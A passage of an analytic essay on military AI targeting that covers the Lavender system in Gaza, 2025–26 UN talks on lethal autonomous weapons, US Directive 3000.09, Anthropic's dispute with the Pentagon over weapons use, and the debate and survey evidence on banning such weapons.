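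People also misidentify targets. According to a study cited in *Crimes of Dispassion*, human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. B. said he trusted statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Nobody has published an error rate for the army's older method, so he may have been right. But that method produced short lists. Even if half the names on a list of 50 were wrong, the army would have marked 25 people by mistake, compared with 3,700 using Lavender.

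### Killing as a system

B. also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz regard such coldness as the danger. Their *Crimes of Dispassion*, published four months before the report on Lavender, is about autonomous weapons, but much of it fits the officers' accounts better than it fits any weapon then in use.

Supporters of autonomous weapons often contrast them with soldiers who kill out of rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz reply that many of the worst killings in history were calm and methodical. Their examples include colonial wars, the Nazi camps and the American "body count" in Vietnam, where commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave troops a reason to count any dead villager as an enemy. They argue that in each case people sorted human beings into a category and then tried to eliminate the category efficiently,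 and that this harms both the victims and the killers. They do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

The people who die become objects in the sense that a classification replaces everything else about them. A man does not know which facts about him the software used, so he cannot correct them. The people who kill gradually stop acting as moral agents. To explain this, Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in 1973:

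- *Authorisation*: someone in authority approves the killing, so those who carry it out feel that they are not really deciding anything.
- *Routinisation*: the work becomes a series of small procedures, which leaves few moments at which a moral question could come up.
- *Dehumanisation*: the victims no longer seem to be people to whom moral rules apply.

The officers described all three. The army told them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, their procedure was little more than checking a voice, and one of them nicknamed junior militants "garbage targets". Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, make a similar case about the Gospel, Israeli software that recommends buildings to bomb. They think human approval of its suggestions should not be reassuring, because such systems are meant to produce more targets, not better ones.

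The claim about objects needs some defence, since the laws of war already let soldiers attack enemies as a category. But a soldier knows that his uniform makes him a target, and he can take it off or raise his hands. A man with a high rating doesn't know he has one, even though something as ordinary as moving house may have raised it, and he has no way to surrender to the system that rated him.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, complains that critics such as Schwarz and Renic do not make clear whether they reject any comparison between people and machines or just expect machines to perform worse. These critics can object to Lavender without settling that question, because people were present throughout and, according to the officers, could have caught many of the software's mistakes if the army had let them try.

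Kelman wrote long before anyone used artificial intelligence to choose targets, and American forces in Vietnam kept body counts without it. Renic and Schwarz accept that no single technology causes this kind of killing. Their argument is therefore strongest as a criticism of how an army organises its work, including its use of software.

### The people who set the thresholds

Heller and Deane-Peter Baker argue that an autonomous weapon decides nothing and only carries out rules that people have made. Their argument is even more plausible for Lavender. People decided that every junior militant was worth bombing at home, chose the training data, and raised and lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target. They also reduced human review to checking that the target's voice was male, and set how many civilians could be killed with him.

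Some arithmetic supports this reply. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombs 100 such houses and Lavender is wrong about ten of the targets, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified people. Without those mistakes, the army would have bombed only the other 90 houses and still killed 900 civilians. Most of the civilian deaths therefore result from the decision to accept ten of them for one junior militant, which better software would not have changed.

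Carrying out that decision required targets, however. Ben Daniel retells an Israeli press account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, two days into the war, why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that the country's leaders already intended destruction on this scale and that artificial intelligence made it possible. His figures include buildings as well as people, so they do not measure Lavender's particular contribution.

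The commander of Unit 8200 wrote that people were a "bottleneck" in the production of targets. That bottleneck had also limited the killing, because when an officer needed hours to build a case against one man, the army could not have bombed the homes of tens of thousands of junior militants, however lenient its rules. Once software removed that limit, only the rules restrained the army, and it had just loosened them. The people who loosened them deserve the blame, but an army that buys such software should know that it is also losing an unwritten limit on killing.

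This is also why Lavender does not produce the responsibility gap that worried Sparrow. According to the officers, commanders knew the error rate before they authorised the lists, so they cannot plead ignorance of the risk. But the individual deaths lack an explanation, because an officer who approved a strike without looking at why the software had marked a man could not tell his family the reason.

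### Deference as an order

In *The AI Commander* (2024), the political scientist James Johnson argues that people who hope human-machine teams will combine a computer's efficiency with human judgement overlook the psychology of working with machines and the pace of modern war. People who come to rely on a system's advice may, in practice, let it make command decisions that are formally theirs.

The officers' account partly fits automation bias. They treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision", and B. said they had checked its results at first but stopped once it proved right most of the time. But automation bias is a tendency in people who are free to doubt the machine, and on this account the army had decided that doubting it was a waste of time. One officer defended the policy by saying that a junior militant was not worth the hours a proper check would take.

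The two problems need different remedies. Training and better displays may help an officer who trusts her software too much, but they will do little for one whose superiors are pressing her for more targets quickly. Johnson's concern about judgement in such teams must therefore also cover the people who decide how much time the team gets.

Junior officers sometimes made large decisions too. One recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Even at B.'s speed, checking them all would have taken him almost seven hours. A human made this decision, but it concerned a quota and involved no judgement about any of the 1,200 people.

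### What survivors know

Nearly everything known about Lavender comes from the people who used it. In *Algorithms of War* (2026), the legal scholar Luke Moffett turns to the testimony of victims, who can supply facts missing from an army's records. For example, a survivor can say who was in a house when the officer had only the software's estimate of how many people would be there.

Israeli officers said that their software miscounted the civilians in homes and that the target was sometimes out, so a strike's predicted death toll could differ from the actual one. A source told +972 Magazine that the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a senior Hamas commander, in Al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023. A resident, Amro Al-Khatib, said that the strike destroyed 16 to 18 houses, that people pulled out about 50 bodies on the first day, and that they went on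 digging for five days. With enough accounts like his, an inquiry could compare predicted and actual deaths.

Nofal was a senior commander, so the case is evidence about the army's casualty limits more than about Lavender. Survivors usually cannot tell whether a strike began with a Lavender rating, an informer or an intercepted call, but they can say whether a dead man was a fighter or a paramedic. The army's 90% figure came from its own staff checking its own data, and asking the neighbours would have been a more independent test.

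### Weapons or decisions

The Zaporizhzhia drone counts as an autonomous weapon and Lavender does not, yet the drone's operators made more of the morally important decisions themselves, since they picked a civilian site in a city. In Gaza, if the officers are right, software picked the people to target, and the officers who approved the targets knew almost nothing about them except their sex.

A rule about weapons would therefore cover only the case in which people decided more. An army could also easily evade it by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon and calling the result decision support. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) suggests that armies may turn to decision-support systems partly to make contested weapons look legitimate, and argues that some designs reduce the person to a "nominal input".

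It would be better to set limits on the decision that a particular person or object may be attacked than on autonomous weapons alone. Those weapons still need their own rules, because nobody can respond to a target's surrender once the weapon can't be recalled. But an army can delegate just as much of the decision when people at a desk approve targets chosen by a machine.

Almost every modern attack depends on some software, even if only for a map or a translation, so this line could cover nearly all of them. The proposal in Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* would stop armies from using artificial intelligence to generate targets at all. That would also rule out software that finds rocket launchers in aerial photographs, even though an officer can check the photograph for a launcher. She cannot confirm that someone is a militant by looking at a rating of 87. The important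 question is whether the person who approves a target can check it against her own evidence and has the time and authority to reject it.

An officer's reasoning is harder to inspect than a weapon, but inspectors could still examine the officer's record of approvals and rejections. If software is wrong about one person in ten, officers who properly review 1,000 of its recommendations should reject roughly 100. If they reject none, their review isn't preventing any mistakes. If they reject 20, all of them women, they are catching only the mistakes they can detect by listening to the target's voice.

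## Three attempts to write limits on delegation into rules

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds can truthfully say that a human made the decision. A rule against such approvals has to specify what the human must do, which systems it covers and who can enforce it. Diplomats in Geneva, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic (the American company that makes the Claude models) have each tried to limit what people may delegate to machines. Their rules differ partly because the three groups make different assumptions about what is wrong with delegation.

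### The Geneva drafts

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as booby traps, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, each in its own protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

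The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is the December 2025 working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It takes a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The draft would ban weapons that no one could use lawfully, and any use whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Every other use would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

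According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36, which launched the phrase "meaningful human control", told the experts that both phrases are shorthand and need specific rules to give them substance. The draft contained several such rules. Users would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon would not be allowed to significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's involvement, even by learning during the mission. Someone would have to be able to switch it off in time, or it would have to disable itself.

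Wood could accept most of the draft, since its limits are roughly those he would place on his anti-tank weapon and it does not require a person to approve each strike. Its restriction on learning would also remove much of the unpredictability that worries Taddeo and Blanchard.

The draft offers less support to people who object to the perfectly reliable drone. It says human control is needed to keep the weapon's use and effects within international law, which makes control a means to lawful results. Heyns wants a human to deliberate even if a machine would reach the same result. The draft leaves a little room for his view only in a clause requiring "due regard for ethical considerations".

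### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. It recommended regulating the rest by limiting their targets, area, duration and situations of use, and by requiring human supervision. It gave both ethical and legal reasons.

The experts' draft did not include the ban on targeting people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add it, along with a rule limiting autonomous weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Unlike a bus carrying soldiers, such objects seldom stop being lawful targets between launch and strike.

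The proposed ban covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them. It also covers any weapon whose target profile represents people. Wood's anti-tank weapon could remain legal because its target profile describes a vehicle, even though a tank has a crew. The Zaporizhzhia drone would break the other proposed rule because a propane tank is not military by nature.

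The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban. It doubts that armies could lawfully use such weapons against people. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Criminals and armed groups might also acquire them.

All three reasons depend on facts that could change, but the prohibition would apply "in all circumstances". It would therefore ban the perfect drone on the ridge, to which the first reason does not apply. The other two might apply, because a group with no interest in the law can copy a weapon that is safe with one army. The ICRC can reach the result that Heyns wants without asking states to agree about dignity. The drawback is that the ban would remain even if an army could show that its drone killed fewer people by mistake than its soldiers did.

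### What the experts removed

On 4 September 2026, the last scheduled day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The experts did adopt a report by consensus, but only after major cuts.

Two news agency reports, Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), summarise a Washington Post account of that day, based on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take ethics into account, and that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

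Other delegations' public statements fit this account. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records Austria complaining that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of provisions on ethics and on how to apply human control in practice. Among the missing elements, France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, one of the few restrictions that both Taddeo and Wood have reason to want.

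The clause on reviewing targets would have been the most relevant to Lavender. Without it, the report mainly concerns weapons that act without a person.

The report's definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair explained, in a transcript published by the United Nations, that the definition excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. It covers a weapon if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks from it. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction.

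### Who wants a treaty

The report went to a conference in November 2026, where the parties would decide what to do next. Their statements in September show that they disagreed widely.

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, South Africa | Negotiate a treaty now, on the basis of the agreed elements |
| Switzerland | Negotiate, possibly combining binding and non-binding rules |
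| France | Open to negotiating a treaty, but willing to accept a weaker mandate for the sake of consensus |
| United Kingdom, China | Continue under a mandate that others can accept; neither called for a treaty |
| India | Continue deliberating, without stigmatising the technology or hindering legitimate research |
| United States | Give experts several more years to clarify how existing law applies, and let states share their practice voluntarily |
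| Russia | Continue discussions, add no restrictions, and let each state choose its own form of control |
| Turkey | Take no step towards a binding treaty; references to control create no new legal standard |

Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages in complying with the law. Arkin argues something similar but treats better compliance as something engineers still have to demonstrate. If existing law already forbids everything wrong with these weapons, a treaty adds little. Austria's statement that humans must always remain in control suggests that Austria thinks the law leaves something out.

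The number of states counted as supporting the treaty depends on what qualifies as support. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among them, just over half. By the middle of the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

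Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a larger figure, from a UN General Assembly vote in October 2026. A state can vote for a resolution without being ready to sign a treaty, so the 163 are not all supporters of a ban.

### The November conference

When the conference began, a majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the final night. Løvold favours a treaty and bases some of the account on what delegates said in the corridors.

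By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposed text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

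According to the legal news service Jurist, the experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent of a stronger outcome.

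The change of verb may make little difference to the drafting, since experts told to "elaborate" a text can make it as strict as experts told to "negotiate" one. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because the group could now fulfil its mandate with a document that only restates existing law. Even a strict draft would need the consent of every party that had opposed it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

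The US directive governs one department, so it does not need anyone else's consent. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually.

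The January 2023 version turns this into procedures. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Lawyers must review it, and a group of senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they are fielded.

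Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, as well as guns that defend a crewed ship or base from incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon. Officials could approve a drone that hunts people if they found it lawful, well tested and suited to its mission. The directive does not require anyone to approve each strike, and its definition of a weapon excludes software that only recommends targets.

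The directive fits the view of Simpson and Müller, who want public authorities to set a standard of reliability and hold engineers and commanders to it. It also fits Wood's view that people can exercise control by setting the rules beforehand. It does not address objections to delegation as such, since all its procedures are ways of reducing error and misuse.

The word "appropriate" sensibly lets the department require more of a drone over a city than of a gun at sea, but it also lets the department decide when its own judgment is good enough. The Patriot shootdowns show the danger of this, because the Army already knew from exercises that identification was unreliable.

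The directive was still under revision when states met in September. The June presidential memorandum had required an update by 3 September, the day before the experts adopted their report. 谭 notes that the government had published no new version by late September. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resembled those that American diplomats had just helped remove from the UN text.

By December the department was also setting up its Autonomous Warfare Command. A directive that relies on senior officials to examine each weapon will be harder to apply well if they have to examine many more weapons quickly.

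### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put language permitting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept it.

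Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He defined these as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He also wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable.

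Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would therefore lapse if the models became reliable enough and the army had proper oversight. But the company described mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights, which better accuracy would not fix. Critics of autonomous weapons who praised Anthropic for sharing their principles were only partly right, because Amodei did not claim that a machine should never select a human target.

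The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The dispute was more about who should have the authority to rule out a weapon than about any weapon the department planned.

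On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts in March.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also noted that the department was free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another statute. It gave more weight to the military's need to manage its AI supply during a conflict than to the company's financial losses, and scheduled a full hearing for May.

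As of April 2026, one designation was blocked and the other was in force. Both rulings were provisional, and neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. A later judgment or settlement could change the company's legal position without resolving that question.

The government has a serious argument about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can dismiss a company's executives. A commander who depends on a model also needs to know that its maker will not withdraw it mid-campaign over a policy disagreement. If only one company could supply the software, its refusal would nearly be a veto over national defence.

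A government's authority to decide how its army fights does not include authority to make every company help. Simpson and Müller's account suggests that Anthropic had a duty to refuse if it sincerely believed its product did not meet the required standard, just as an engineer should not certify a bridge she expects to collapse. The engineer may be wrong, and the government may hire another, but its right to do so is not evidence that the bridge is safe.

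The Pentagon found another supplier in OpenAI, which announced an agreement within hours of the deadline and published part of the contract. Under the published terms, OpenAI's models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. That clause by itself excludes rather little, because the directive requires appropriate human judgment but not a person's approval of each strike. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to use in a drone that has lost its radio link.

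A promise to follow department policy also changes whenever the department changes its policy. Anthropic's term would not have changed with the policy, but it covered only the army's use of one company's models.

### The rules applied to earlier cases

This table compares the ICRC's proposed rules, the 2023 directive and Anthropic's term on autonomous weapons. The last column covers the hypothetical case where each system runs on Claude.

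| Case | ICRC's proposals | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives at propane tanks in a city | Forbidden | Could be fielded only after testing, legal review and senior approval | Refused |
| Anti-tank weapon beyond recall | Permitted if users can limit its effects | Permitted after the same steps | Refused until the models are reliable enough |
| Perfect drone that kills a sentry | Forbidden | Permitted after the same steps | The objection from reliability would lapse |
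| Lavender | Not covered, because officers approve the targets | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the three attempts would have stopped officers from approving Lavender's targets without checking them. Amodei said the Pentagon was already using Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and he did not object to that work. The law of war still applies to unchecked approvals, but it governs the attack and sets no minimum time for an officer to review the software's recommendation.

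### From wrong to banned

In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Deane-Peter Baker opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, mainly by arguing that none of the usual objections to them is strong enough to justify one. Like Heller, he also holds that these weapons only carry out human decisions. If he is right, the sensible response to a dangerous weapon is to regulate how people build and use it, as with other weapons.

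This works best if supporters of a ban have the burden of proof. Baker can fairly put it on them, because a ban would also stop weapons that might spare civilians. But while the evidence is incomplete, using a weapon until it is proven dangerous puts the people under attack at risk, and holding it back until it is proven safe risks the lives of people whom a better weapon would have saved. Baker's arguments against the in-principle objections do not settle which risk is worse.

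A ban would also be hard to verify, because a drone that needs an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not. An army could switch from one to the other with a software update. Inspectors can count missiles or test a factory for nerve agents, but they could not easily confirm that such software does not exist.

That difficulty is greatest for a ban on developing the weapons. Violations of a ban on using them against people would sometimes leave evidence, since specialists learned a good deal from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. States could also require each weapon to record its settings and any human approval. A government could falsify or withhold the records, but it can do the same with evidence of other war crimes, which are still worth prohibiting.

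Whether states would obey an imperfectly verified ban depends on how much they could gain by cheating. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, an arms race at 1, and being the only one without the weapons at 0. If being the only one with them is worth 4, the state does better by building them whatever its rival does, and only enforcement can sustain the ban. If it is worth 2, the state does better by abstaining as long as it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to abstain too, so inspectors would only have to give each state that much confidence in the other.

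The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a ban might work for some weapons and not for others. A drone that can find tanks despite jamming gives an army a large advantage over an enemy without one. A small drone that hunts individuals may be less decisive against a well-equipped army and more useful to assassins, so governments would have more reason to want everyone to give it up.

Supporters of a ban also hope that it would stigmatise the weapons, even in states that did not sign. Two earlier bans give them some reason for hope. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned blinding lasers before armies had widely adopted them. Two years later, after CCW talks had produced only restrictions on anti-personnel mines, most countries agreed to ban them in a separate treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, but many governments destroyed their stocks.

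More recent events count against relying on stigma. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined the mine treaty when they felt fairly safe, but in 2025 they decided to leave it because they feared Russia and thought mines might help them survive. Autonomous drones have already proved more useful in Ukraine than blinding lasers ever did, so states could be more tempted to abandon a ban on such drones.

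Løvold thinks states that want rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as they did for mines. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September that moving the talks could deepen divisions. A treaty among willing states could be stricter because it would not need Russian or American consent. But The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant governments have the technology. The treaty would at first bind mainly states that are less likely to use the weapons, and its effect on the others would depend largely on public opinion.

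### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

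Three of the uses, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes, were non-lethal. Two helped people attack by identifying targets for air strikes or suggesting options during combat. The last was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated this system lowest, but only the United Kingdom's average, 3.89, was below 4, the middle of the scale.

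Respondents also said whether they opposed lethal autonomy on principle, for instance because machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Their answers barely predicted their support for military AI in general. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, while each point of principled opposition was associated with only 0.01 points less. Principled opposition predicted support for the autonomous system alone much more strongly, but belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor.

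People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear AI and therefore want their own army to have it. Others may simply see AI as important, in both good and bad ways. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish these explanations.

The results count against Sparrow's appeal to convention, which depends on a widely shared belief that sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful. In eight of the nine countries, the average answer leaned towards accepting an autonomous system that destroys enemy units. But the question described a defensive system and did not mention civilians, errors or a drone searching a town for people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled opposition would matter more for an offensive weapon. They did not ask whether the law should ban either kind of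 weapon, and they did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

Public opinion has some legal standing. The December 2025 draft repeated the Martens clause, an old principle that people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Supporters of a ban have used this clause to argue that public revulsion counts against autonomous weapons. The survey gives them evidence of unease about removing people from lethal decisions, but not of a general demand for prohibition.

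Public opinion also cannot show whether using the weapons is wrong. Most people in a country could approve of a drone even if using it wrongs the soldiers it kills, or be disgusted by one that would save their own children. Opinion is better evidence of whether a rule would last, because a government is more likely to keep a ban under pressure if its voters would object to breaking it. Pollsters would learn more about whether voters would object by asking about a specific weapon, its expected errors and the alternative to using it than by asking about killer robots.
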